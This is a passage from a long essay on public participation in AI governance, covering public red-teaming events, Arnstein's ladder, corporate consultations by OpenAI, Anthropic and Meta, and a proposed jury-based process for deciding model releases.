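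The same chatbot answer can be used to find flaws or to judge acceptable risk. If a model gives a tenant false information about eviction, an engineer can add the conversation to a test set and check whether the next version does better. The tenant's neighbours might instead ask why the housing office replaced its telephone line with a chatbot. Singh and co-authors describe the engineer as scaling a public concern down to fit a technical procedure, and the neighbours as scaling a technical fault up into a public issue.

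Companies have put more effort into the instrumental kind, which is easier to use. It resembles the "report" button on social media, which reduces a complaint to one of a few categories. It can also benefit the company more than the people who provide it. A community college student who took part in the 2023 event told Singh and colleagues that companies looked good for listening to communities when they were really "just harvesting data".

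People can give deliberative feedback without an organised event. Artists have done so by protesting against image generators, flagging AI-made pictures on art sites and suing the developers. They object that companies trained the models on their work without permission or payment. No prompt could have revealed that as a flaw, because it concerns how the companies built the models.

The two kinds of feedback reflect an argument from the 1920s between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann had written propaganda during the First World War and knew how easily people could be misled. In *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public*, he argued that modern life had become too complicated for ordinary citizens to govern. Under democratic theory, they were supposed to hold an informed opinion on every public question, and Lippmann admitted that even he didn't have time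 for that. He thought experts and officials should run things, while the public occasionally stepped in to support or oppose the people in charge and make sure they kept to the rules.

Dewey agreed that most people can't do the experts' work but drew a different conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems*, he compared the citizen to someone wearing a shoe, who knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who never hear from citizens will end up serving the interests of a few. He also thought that a public forms only when people affected by the same problem find each other and work out what they want, and that they need places to do this.

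Lippmann could have approved of public red-teaming as a way to check whether companies keep their promises, much as the 2024 participants checked a model card. Dewey would have liked people reporting the problems they experience, but would have asked whether they could also discuss them with each other and with the experts. Neither thought citizens should do the technical work, but they disagreed about whether citizens can work out what it should aim at. The same question separates premise 3 from the weaker claim that volunteers supply useful evidence. A competition in which people sit at separate laptops and collect points allows very little of the discussion Dewey wanted.

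### Hands-on testing in Tulsa

The best argument that testing a model can improve people's judgement about it comes from a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma. SeedAI and Black Tech Street, which had worked together on the 2023 DEF CON event, held "Hack the Future: Greenwood". The Black Wall Street Times (2024) announced that it would take place on February 22 and 23 at the Greenwood Cultural Center and bring in local residents with little experience of AI. The organisers called it purple-teaming, a security term for attackers (red) and defenders (blue) working together.

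Unlike the Las Vegas organisers, SeedAI planned for Black Tech Street and community advisers to select the challenges. It also planned for the results to inform decision-makers, and hoped for more than 300 participants. Carson, its founder, told the US Senate beforehand that the event would combine red-teaming with trying out real uses "in key areas of Black life", and would connect promising applications with local funders.

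One resident asked a language model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under Lake Lanier, a reservoir. The model couldn't answer. An engineer in California would probably not have thought of the question. The resident also learned that language models, because they are trained on text, have the least information about places whose history people passed on by word of mouth. Someone who has seen this can better decide whether a school should use the model to teach local history.

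In another task, participants used a model to plan the launch of a business, including its finances and marketing, which let them see what the technology might do for them. People can't judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what they would get in return, and an event devoted entirely to failures doesn't show them that.

Hands-on testing may also teach some things better than a lecture. Members of a citizens' jury hear witnesses say that chatbots can be confidently wrong, while participants in Tulsa could see this for themselves on a subject they knew better than a witness would. They don't have to trust an expert's account of the fault, and they may ask the next expert they meet harder questions. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that such events were valuable because people discovered they could make a model say anything and wondered whether they should trust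 it.

But personal experience can mislead people about how common something is. Someone who breaks a chatbot in ten minutes may think it fails constantly, while someone who gets a good business plan from it may think it hardly ever fails. Both would need figures on how often it fails in ordinary use. The Tulsa event was also too advanced for some beginners. One participant put the skill level in the room at "level zero to level one" and compared the programme to feeding caviar to a baby who should have started with milk.

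Singh and colleagues don't report that the residents reached a joint view on which risks they would accept, or that a decision-maker responded to them. The event left people better prepared to judge which risks are acceptable, which is valuable, and it could have been a good first day of a longer process. To support Premise 3, they would also have had to make that judgement.

### What lay people should not have to decide

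Testing may prepare people to judge risk, but an AI risk specialist who helped to organise a public event doubted that they should make the decisions. The specialist told Singh and colleagues that members of the public don't need to be involved in the technical details and "just want to be protected". This view, which is close to Lippmann's, is right for some decisions but too sweeping overall, because people disagree about what they want protection from and what they would give up for it.

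If a hospital reports that criminals used a popular AI model to break into its computers, someone has to find out exactly how the model helped. This takes specialists who know the model and the hospital's systems, and 50 randomly chosen citizens would only slow them down. The details are also dangerous, because anyone who learned them could attack another hospital. And someone must decide within hours whether to switch the model off, although other hospitals may depend on it. A citizens' assembly like France's climate convention, which took nine months, would be too slow for that decision.

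One proposal for citizens' assemblies on AI divides the work accordingly. An assembly would set out beforehand what society values, how much risk it will accept in pursuing those values, and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose the incident, and officials would respond quickly within the assembly's limits. Afterwards an assembly would review whether the officials had acted properly. In the hospital case, citizens might have agreed a year earlier that officials may suspend a model for three days if it is helping criminals to endanger patients, but must publish their reasons within a month.

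This division lets lay people decide what risk is acceptable, which red-teaming events don't ask them to do, and spares them the work they would do badly. Secrecy need not prevent this, because citizens can decide how much danger to accept from a weapon without seeing the instructions for making it. But they would have to rely on a summary of the evidence, and its writer could make the danger look larger or smaller. Elected representatives could check the summary if they were allowed to see the secret material in a secure setting, as Lazar suggests for the armed forces.

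A more serious difficulty is that values set in advance can be too vague to constrain anyone. Every AI company could promise to avoid "unacceptable risk" and carry on as before. An assembly would have to set a limit that could be checked by later testing, such as how many harmless questions a filter may block for each dangerous one it stops.

Technical and moral questions are also harder to separate than the proposal assumes. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that choosing to measure one harm first delays work on the others, because developers can't properly understand a problem they haven't measured. If specialists alone choose what to measure, they also decide whose problems come first. An assembly that sets values should therefore have a say in what the specialists measure, even if it never reviews any code.

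Reviewing a decision afterwards works only if mistakes can still be corrected. If an assembly criticised officials for suspending a model too long, the officials could do better next time. But once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and a review would come too late to stop people misusing them. Citizens would need to have their say on a decision like that before the company acts.

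## How to tell real input from symbolic engagement

Citizens could speak up before a company publishes a model's weights and still have no effect, because nothing makes the company listen. Premise 4 of the argument for public red-teaming is that the decision-maker must take account of the participants' judgement. A judge who hears both sides before deciding has taken account of the loser's case, but one who wrote the ruling before the hearing has not, even if the ruling is correct.

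Participation is symbolic when it has no real chance of affecting the decision. This can happen even when the organisers are sincere, because a research team may want to hear from people but have no say over what the company launches. Outsiders can't see a company's intentions, and almost every company says it values the public's views, so outsiders need signs they can observe.

### Arnstein's ladder

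Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens over the outcome.

| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Citizen power |
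| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats where decisions are made | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens can negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, and officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens about plans and rights | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" the citizens | Nonparticipation |
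| 1. Manipulation | Citizens sit on committees meant to win support for officials' plans | Nonparticipation |

The lower rungs come from real cases. In Pennsylvania, a hospital doctor told a father to take his seriously ill baby home and feed it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the board of a local anti-poverty agency, it invited him to child care classes and promised that someone would telephone the hospital's director, but it did not investigate the hospital. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented an already drafted funding proposal to 300 residents, asked for a show of hands on each part, and called this "participation in planning".

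By this measure, most public red-teaming events are consultation at best. Danish lay panels and British citizens' juries reach placation, because they only advise.

The ladder's main weakness is that it ranks every process by the power it transfers. That made sense for residents with a strong claim to run their own neighbourhoods, but it makes less sense when participants have no better claim than anyone else. If OpenAI let the 30 highest scorers in a red-teaming contest decide whether to release a model, the process would rank near the top of the ladder. A jury of 100 people, chosen by lot, who heard a week of evidence and then advised a regulator would be on the fifth rung, yet the rest of the public would have more reason to accept a decision that drew on the jury's advice.

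Arnstein acknowledged several other limits of her ladder. Citizens don't all want the same thing, and neither do officials. A ladder that described real life might need 150 rungs. The same practice can also belong on different rungs, because a city may hire poor residents for their skills or to keep them quiet.

It is therefore hard to place a method on Arnstein's ladder by its name alone. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) tried to do this for methods that people in AI companies had mentioned. It put citizens' juries under citizen power, although most juries only advise, and surveys under nonparticipation, although Arnstein had treated them as a form of consultation. Where a jury or a survey belongs depends on what the sponsor does with it.

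### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent scale for measuring how much authority an AI developer hands over. Its six "Democracy Levels" are inspired by the levels engineers use to describe self-driving cars. The table applies the Democracy Levels to the release of a model.

| Level | Who decides | A release decision at this level |
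|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | The company releases the model when it likes |
| 1 | The company, after asking the public if it chooses to | A panel advises against release, and the company does what it thinks best |
| 2 | A democratic process, unless the company uses a veto whose rules it set in advance | The panel's conditions apply unless the board rejects them on grounds it has already published |
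| 3 | A democratic process, with no veto | The company must follow the panel's decision |
| 4 | As at level 3, and the process starts automatically | Every model above a certain capability goes to a panel |
| 5 | Democratic bodies, which also decide when and how to use such processes | Those bodies choose which models need a panel and how it works |

This scale avoids Arnstein's problem by assessing the quality of a process separately from its power. Its designers ask whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can bind itself, and whether outside watchdogs exist. They warn that moving a poor process to a higher level can be risky because it may commit the company to a bad decision. A company can also be at different levels for different decisions, such as level 2 for releases and level 4 for the rules its models follow.

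Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision substantially affects third parties who can't reasonably avoid the effects. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

The scale is less useful for comparing existing exercises, because nearly all of them are at level 1. It puts NanoJury UK, whose sponsors did not reply, at the same level as the juries whose reasoning reappeared in the Information Commissioner's guidance. The difference between those two cases matters more for premise 4 than the difference between levels 4 and 5. A company at level 1 may interpret the public's advice however it wishes, or ignore it. At level 2 it has to act on the advice or openly use its veto. A duty to respond falls between the two levels, since the company may still reject the advice but has to say so.

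### Five conditions for real input

A sponsor can ignore participants by deciding before they speak, asking them about something else, burying their answer, passing it to nobody in particular, or falsely claiming to have acted on it. Each suggests a condition that outsiders can check. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) covers some of the same points, treating collective control as a matter of who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input becomes influence.

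For input to be real, the decision must still be open when participants speak. Signs that it is closed may include a launch date that has already been announced, or an invitation to comment on the wording of a policy but not on whether to adopt it. A company can meet this condition even when it shows the public a finished model, as long as it is prepared to delay the release. It could show this by publishing the date of the decision and a list of what might change.

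Participants also need some control over the question, or they may have to choose between options that leave out what they most want. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers put play areas for small children near the top of their wish lists. Most of them did not know what else was on offer, and they might have ranked the play areas lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. This condition is a matter of degree, since the British jurors who considered AI explanations still seem to have influenced the guidance even though they could not change their question.

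If the sponsor controls publication, an unwelcome result can go unpublished, as the report on the CAMLIS red-teaming exercise did. The sponsor may also try to change the result before anyone sees it. An employee of a large technology company told Groves and colleagues about an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. To prevent this, someone other than the sponsor must be free to publish the findings, apart from details that would help an attacker.

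For public input to be real, a named body must have a duty to respond to it. The Pennsylvania father was promised that "someone" would telephone, so nobody would be responsible if the call never happened. A company makes the same kind of promise when it says public input "will inform our thinking". The body should have the power to make the decision, as a board or the committee that approves releases does, so a reply from the public relations department would not be enough.

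Finally, someone who doesn't work for the sponsoring company must be able to check what followed by comparing the text or test results from before and after. Otherwise, the company can say that the public "shaped" a product, and outsiders can't tell which part. Feffer and colleagues found this problem in the red-teaming exercises they studied. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so it was hard to judge whether they had addressed the risks testers found.

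If the decision is already closed, meeting the other four conditions can't make up for it. Meeting all five gives participants a real chance of influence but doesn't guarantee it, because the company may reject every recommendation for good reasons. Participants can also influence a company that meets none of the conditions, if the right employee happens to read the findings and is persuaded. But influence that depends on luck doesn't satisfy premise 4, which requires that the company must take account of participants.

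### OpenAI's grants and survey

AI companies have run several consultations on what people want from AI. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI wanted methods that would work online and on a large scale, and each experiment had to include at least 500 people. OpenAI said clearly that the results would not bind the company.

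One team organised video calls in which an AI system guided groups of three or four people. Another showed people short cases, such as a guest who refuses to leave an apartment, and asked them to choose between a model's possible replies. A third worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace its pictures back to the artists whose work it drew on, so they could get credit or payment.

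For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly read the teams' reports, approached all ten teams and heard from representatives of about half of them. The representatives said OpenAI had not tried to steer the projects, but many had the impression that it was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. These were only impressions, and OpenAI had not answered the researchers' enquiry. Still, the teams had worked with the company for months and were better placed than most outsiders to notice a lack of interest.

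Moats and Ganguly also criticise the programme's assumptions that participation should be scalable, concern one general model, take one form, produce abstract principles, aim for consensus and use representative samples. They tried a different approach with a few teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. They expected complaints about Western examples, but the teachers didn't mind those. One teacher worried instead that if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes for the whole country, students would learn to predict the questions. A vote on principles probably wouldn't have revealed this concern.

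A small community can lose every vote in a representative sample, even on matters that affect it most. But this objection to representative samples is less convincing when a decision affects everyone, because an unrepresentative group can't show what most people would accept.

The article also quotes Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation PopVox, who argued that an exercise with nothing at stake is "market research", because a process must be binding to be democratic. Her standard is too strict, because it would rule out the Danish lay panels that only advised parliament. But "market research" does describe a consultation whose sponsor owes the participants no reply.

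After the grants, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products, OODA Loop reported. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the team's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants did not read the Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to it, and OpenAI counted how often the two rankings agreed.

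Participants and a model that ranked responses using OpenAI's Model Spec agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate the public's agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how the model read the rules. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

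LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more closely tailored political content because someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

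Unlike NanoJury UK's sponsors, OpenAI therefore gave reasons for saying no. Its refusal on political content may also have been right, since someone comparing four answers on a screen has little reason to think about what ten million tailored messages might do to an election. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the decision. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it concedes that such an automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that schemes like this can be "democratic in name only", depending on how the organisers turn people's input into rules.

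After the survey, OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Many of the criteria are in the participants' own words. In a test with 982 people, scores based on the criteria predicted which of two answers a person preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone can now use the data to measure how far a model departs from what the participants wanted. The researchers stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, so publishing them did not commit the company to anything.

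### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic gave participants more control over the question. In 2023 it ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the two organizations invited about 1,000 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform for finding out what large groups think.

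*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that turns the public's preferences into a "constitution", or written set of principles, and then trains a language model to follow it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the resulting research model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added one principle from the public exercise, on respecting disability rights. The exercise thus changed a product, which is one level higher on the scale of influence than changing a model card, as happened at DEF CON in 2024. But a single principle may have made little difference to Claude's answers.

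Anthropic (2023) said in a policy brief that the method increases "representation, accountability, and transparency". The claims about representation and transparency are fair, since the company consulted a cross-section of Americans and published their constitution beside its own. Accountability is harder to see, because Anthropic had not said in advance how it would choose which rules to use in Claude, so nobody could hold it to a promise. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at level 1 and point out that setting criteria in advance could have raised it to level 2.

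In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution that the company says has an even more central role in training than earlier versions. It describes Anthropic's own intentions and is "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Voting in 2023 had not given people a right to a say in the rewrite.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has consulted people more regularly. Its Community Forums bring together a representative sample from each of several countries. Participants read background material, discuss the topic online in groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator, question experts, and answer a survey before and after. Meta lists these forums, along with a 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, its network of virtual worlds:

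| Forum | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | 257 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
| AI agents, 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| AI agents, with other companies, 2025 | 503 | India, United States |

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run Meta's forums and publishes the results, so Meta can't easily hide unwelcome ones. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* announced the findings of the 2023 forum.

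Meta sets the agenda, however. It looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect a whole area of policy, "not just a single product". A forum could therefore discuss how AI agents should behave, but not whether to release a particular agent.

Meta promises to publish updates on what each forum has changed. In March 2026, its overview of the forums listed one product change, a speech detection tool called mute assist that creators can use in its virtual worlds. Meta says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in that decision. The overview listed no change to an AI model, more than two years after the first forum on generative AI. Meta says results can take time and feed into many decisions. That may be true, but it also makes the effects very difficult to check.

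| Condition | OpenAI's 2025 survey | Anthropic's 2023 exercise | Meta's forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is still open | Partly: parts of the Model Spec could change | Partly: fully for a research model, uncertain for Claude | Unclear: Meta names no specific decision |
| Participants can shape the question | No: OpenAI chose the prompts | Partly: people could add rules | No: Meta sets the agenda |
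| The sponsor does not control publication | No, though OpenAI released the data | No, though Anthropic released the public constitution | Yes: Stanford publishes the results |
| A named body has a duty to respond | No: OpenAI gave some reasons by choice | No | Partly: Meta promises updates, but not an answer to each finding |
| Someone can check what followed | Partly: the data and the Spec are public | Partly: one rule is traceable to Claude | Partly: Meta names one product change |

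None of these consultations meets all five conditions, and none was about whether to train, release or withdraw a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored democratic control of alignment but do not seem to have "meaningfully adopted" it.

The 2024 red-teaming event at DEF CON did better, on a small scale. Participants chose which flaws to report in OLMo's model card. A panel in the room judged their reports and could rewrite the card, which anyone could then read. Premise 4 was roughly true of that card, but it has not been true of any release decision, because no company is known to have promised to answer volunteers' findings before releasing a model.

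### Inside the companies

Groves and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners in commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees generally liked the idea of public participation, but the study found that companies used it piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions, and saw little lasting effect from it.

Participation takes time and money, and it was often unclear who in a company was responsible for it. Employees who championed it could end up working against the direction of the rest of the firm, without reward. They also had little reason to publish what they learned, since their employers might regard the methods as trade secrets or worry about bad publicity. One interviewee recalled that earlier consultation at their company had amounted to "we talked to some Black people", after which the company declared that it was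 being fair.

People also find it harder to give useful input on a general-purpose model, which has thousands of possible uses, than on a product whose purpose they know. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, and the company did not find the results useful.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, and all took place before the consultations by OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies may have improved since. But many of the interviewees volunteered because they already knew about public participation, and even they could describe few examples from their own work. A random sample of employees would probably have known of even fewer.

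### Security theatre

Some critics think that red-teaming itself can become symbolic. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating it as a cure for every AI risk comes close to "security theatre", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They also argue that public discussion of red-teaming does more to calm regulators than to offer them a concrete solution.

All six red-teaming exercises examined in one study found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The study suggests one reason is that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because their interests conflict with doing so. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but they usually have no power to stop a release.

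Six cases, mostly from companies' own reports, are a small and possibly skewed sample, since a company that shelves a model has less reason to publish a paper about it. Releasing a model after fixing its faults can also be reasonable. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 shows that tests can stop a launch, but those tests were internal, and the company had the authority to act on them.

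Feffer and colleagues see some value in red-teaming, which in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Whether the exercise is merely symbolic depends on what the company says afterwards. Outsiders learn something if, for example, it says that volunteers found 40 flaws and that it has fixed 31, but if it says only that thousands of people tested the model, they may feel reassured without knowing whether anything changed.

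### Protest and contestation

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that orderly deliberation can hide disagreement. Participants who look for common ground may leave out whatever divides them, and organisers may not notice because a final report that everyone can sign doesn't show what was omitted. Companies may also keep contentious subjects off the agenda, deliberately or not, steering people towards changes that hardly affect the business.

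They want the public to be able to challenge companies' decisions from outside, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent information. Company consultations seldom give participants the ability to organise. A thousand people who rank chatbot answers at home don't meet each other, so they can't easily campaign together if the company ignores them. The members of France's climate convention could meet again and grade the government's response.

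Protesters can also raise objections that no consultation has invited. In San Francisco, activists put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to object to their presence on the streets. A survey on how such cars should behave at junctions would not have recorded that objection. Cohen and Suzor note that some activists are understandably wary of "consultation theatre" and of organisers who want to absorb their energy.

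This is a good argument against relying on consultation alone, but it doesn't show that consultation reduces protest. Denmark had lay panels, hundreds of local meetings and active campaigners at the same time, and each gave the others material to use. Cohen and Suzor themselves want contestation alongside deliberation. The danger is greater when a company uses its consultation to dismiss critics, for instance by telling artists who object to AI training that a representative sample has already approved the rules.

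People also need a way to object once a model is in use, because they may discover harms that nobody asked about when the public helped write its rules. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that work on "democratic" AI has focused on the design of models, although democratic legitimacy also depends on people being able to revoke consent. It proposes ways for the public to collectively report problems with deployed systems.

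### Is some input better than none?

Developers can reply that they don't have to consult the public, and that imperfect consultation is better than none. A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to the forums was "very real", and that a more diverse and democratic set of inputs "can only be a good thing" for its products.

Ovadya and colleagues make a more careful version of this case. They think it is often more helpful to compare a company with its own past or its competitors than with an ideal. Companies and the public both need practice, and trying to hand over too much power at once can backfire. Developers also know their systems better than governments do and can act faster. Two of the researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in this argument, but the paper still places Meta's AI forums no higher than level 1.

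The reply works when the input improves a product and the company describes that input accurately. Some users may be better off because Claude's constitution mentions disability rights, and they would have missed that benefit if Anthropic had waited for a perfect process.

Participation can do harm. Arnstein warned that it lets the people in power claim that they considered all sides while only some sides benefit. A company that has already made up its mind can use a consultation to make the decision look shared. The consultation may also persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. OpenAI acknowledged this risk by citing research on "participation washing" in its call for proposals. In either case, the public could end up worse off than if there had been no consultation, because without one, people would at least know that the company had decided alone.

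An organisation can also use public input on a small decision to claim that the public influenced a larger one. A landlord might let tenants choose the hallway's colour, then tell the council that tenants had a say in running the building. That would be true, but the tenants had no say over the rent. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company invests in public feedback such as collective alignment to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That aim may be sincere, but so far participants have ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI picked, and OpenAI has decided which of their preferences to follow.

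A company can avoid taking undeserved credit by stating which decision participants could affect, what it changed because of their input, and which decisions it did not put to them. For a public red-teaming event before a launch, it would have to say whether anything the volunteers found could have stopped the release.

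## Designing a process that could bear on an AI safety decision

Volunteers can stop a release only if someone with the power to stop it has agreed to listen to them. Suppose a parliament has given a government agency that power. A developer applies to release a model that can work unsupervised for days and is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Hospitals want to use it to repair their systems, but criminals would use it to break into those systems. The agency has to decide whether to allow the release, and on what conditions.

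Amodei has called for a law that would create roughly this power. In a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he wants a well-defined process for blocking a release, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but thinks that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of risk-assessment science. An agency can at least make those calls openly.

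In the design below, members of the public first test the model. A jury of about 40 people then hears the results and recommends what risk to accept and on what conditions. The agency then publishes a decision that responds to each finding and recommendation. The agency makes the final decision because parliament can overrule or replace it, while the jurors are unelected.

### A pool of jurors, recruited beforehand

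Recruiting a jury is slow, so an independent office does most of it before any developer applies. The office invites 8,000 people chosen at random. If 5% accept, which is within the usual range for mini-publics, the pool has 400 members. They serve for two years and get one paid day of training in how AI models work.

When an application arrives, the office draws the jury from the pool by lot, with quotas. In the worst of the three cases Germann reports, only 52% of the people selected turned up, so the office draws 77 people to get 40 even at that rate. A jury of 40 will usually include at least two people from a group that makes up 5% of the population, and it can split into five tables of eight.

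A permanent panel would be simpler. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a proposed American council of 100 people who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing and select sets of principles for AI models. Its members would know far more than jurors with one day's training. But every developer would know their names for two years, which would give lobbyists plenty of time to approach them. With a pool, nobody knows who will hear a case until shortly before it starts.

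The office also needs quotas based on how worried people are about AI. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Micha (2026) ran experiments on which traits make people feel an assembly represents them. Political alignment and views on the topic mattered more than demographic traits. Micha also found that panels balanced by demographics and political alignment matched the spread of concern about climate change no better than panels picked purely at random. So an office that balances a jury by age, region and party can't assume it has also balanced opinions about AI.

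A jury drawn purely at random could misrepresent public opinion by enough to matter. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. On an American jury of 40, that share would be 25 seats. A purely random draw would miss the true share by more than five percentage points about half the time, and Germann's Irish experiment suggests that a five-point gap is enough to halve the legitimacy that a mini-public adds. Setting the quota requires only a short questionnaire when people join the pool and a national survey for comparison.

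### Stage one: the public test

In the first week, the office invites the public to nominate groups that the model might help or harm. Twelve people drawn from the pool choose eight of these groups, and those twelve can't then sit on the jury. In this case they might choose hospital technicians, patients who depend on machines at home, small businesses and speakers of a minority language. Each group sends three people. These 24 people write half of the test's challenges, and the agency's specialists write the other half.

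Splitting the work this way helps because specialists working alone might never consider what happens when a frightened patient uses the model to reset a ventilator, while the groups working alone might miss a danger that nobody has experienced yet. Having people drawn by lot choose the groups also makes it harder for the agency to invite only those it favours, though well-organised groups will still find it easier to get nominated.

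The test lasts two weeks and has three parts. Several hundred volunteers work online and can win prizes for flaws they show to be systematic, as at DEF CON in 2024. They may also report flaws that no challenge covers. Meanwhile, 30 vetted specialists test the model's most dangerous abilities on a secure site. To measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, 1,000 ordinary people also use it for their own tasks.

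The office's staff then try to reproduce each reported flaw and enter the ones they can in a numbered register. The developer has a week to reply to each entry by repairing the flaw, disputing it or explaining why it doesn't matter. The register includes the reply, but the developer can't edit the finding.

### Dangerous and confidential findings

Suppose a specialist gets the model to find an unknown weakness in the software of a common hospital pump and write a working attack. Publishing the finding would endanger patients, but hiding it completely would leave the jurors to judge the model without knowing the worst thing anyone found.

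The office seals the technical details and tells the pump's manufacturer at once. The jurors get a summary written by two specialists, one chosen by the developer and one by its critics. If the specialists can't agree, the jurors read both versions. They might learn that a skilled tester needed six hours to produce a working attack on common hospital equipment, and that after the developer changed the safeguards, 18 of 20 further attempts failed. A small committee of elected representatives may see the sealed details and check that the summary is fair.

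Security researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A flaw reported at the end of the test, in week 4, would therefore stay sealed until about week 17, well after the agency has decided. The public register should still show that the finding exists, how serious it is and when the office expects to unseal it.

Developers will want to seal more than this. A company might claim that a list of its model's failures is a trade secret. The office should seal details only if they would help an attacker or help someone copy the model, not because they would embarrass the company. A tester who thinks the office has wrongly sealed a finding can appeal to a judge, which makes it harder to withhold an unwelcome result the way the report on the CAMLIS exercise was withheld.

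### Legal protection for testers

A volunteer who breaks a model's safeguards usually also breaks the company's terms of use. The company could close her account or sue her, and in some countries a prosecutor could charge her with misusing a computer. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to use the main anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

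In this design, the law that gives the agency its power also protects registered testers. A developer that applies for permission gives up the right to sue them or to close their accounts for anything they do within the rules of the test. Prosecutors may not charge them for it either. If a tester follows the rules and damage still results, the agency pays for it.

The rules have to be short enough for a volunteer to remember. Testers stay inside the test environment, which has no connection to real hospitals or anyone else's computers. They report a dangerous finding within a day, keep no copy and tell nobody else. Anyone who sells a finding or uses it against a real target loses the protection. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to possess for any purpose, so the office should leave tests for it to police specialists.

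Testers may publish everything else once the register is out. A non-disclosure agreement that covered the whole test would protect the company's reputation as well as the public. The protection should continue after release, because people will keep finding flaws for as long as anyone uses the model.

### Stage two: the jury

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Austin that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman could be right about the trade-off, and a jury might agree with him, but the jurors would first have to hear which bad things happen, how often and to whom.

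The jury meets for three weekends. On the first, jurors learn how to read the register and question the people who ran the test. They also receive a draft of the question: may the developer release this model, and if so, on what conditions? They can add to it, as members of a Danish lay panel can. They might ask whether the developer should release a weaker version, or why hospitals can't have the model before everyone else. They can also ask the office for a few extra tests.

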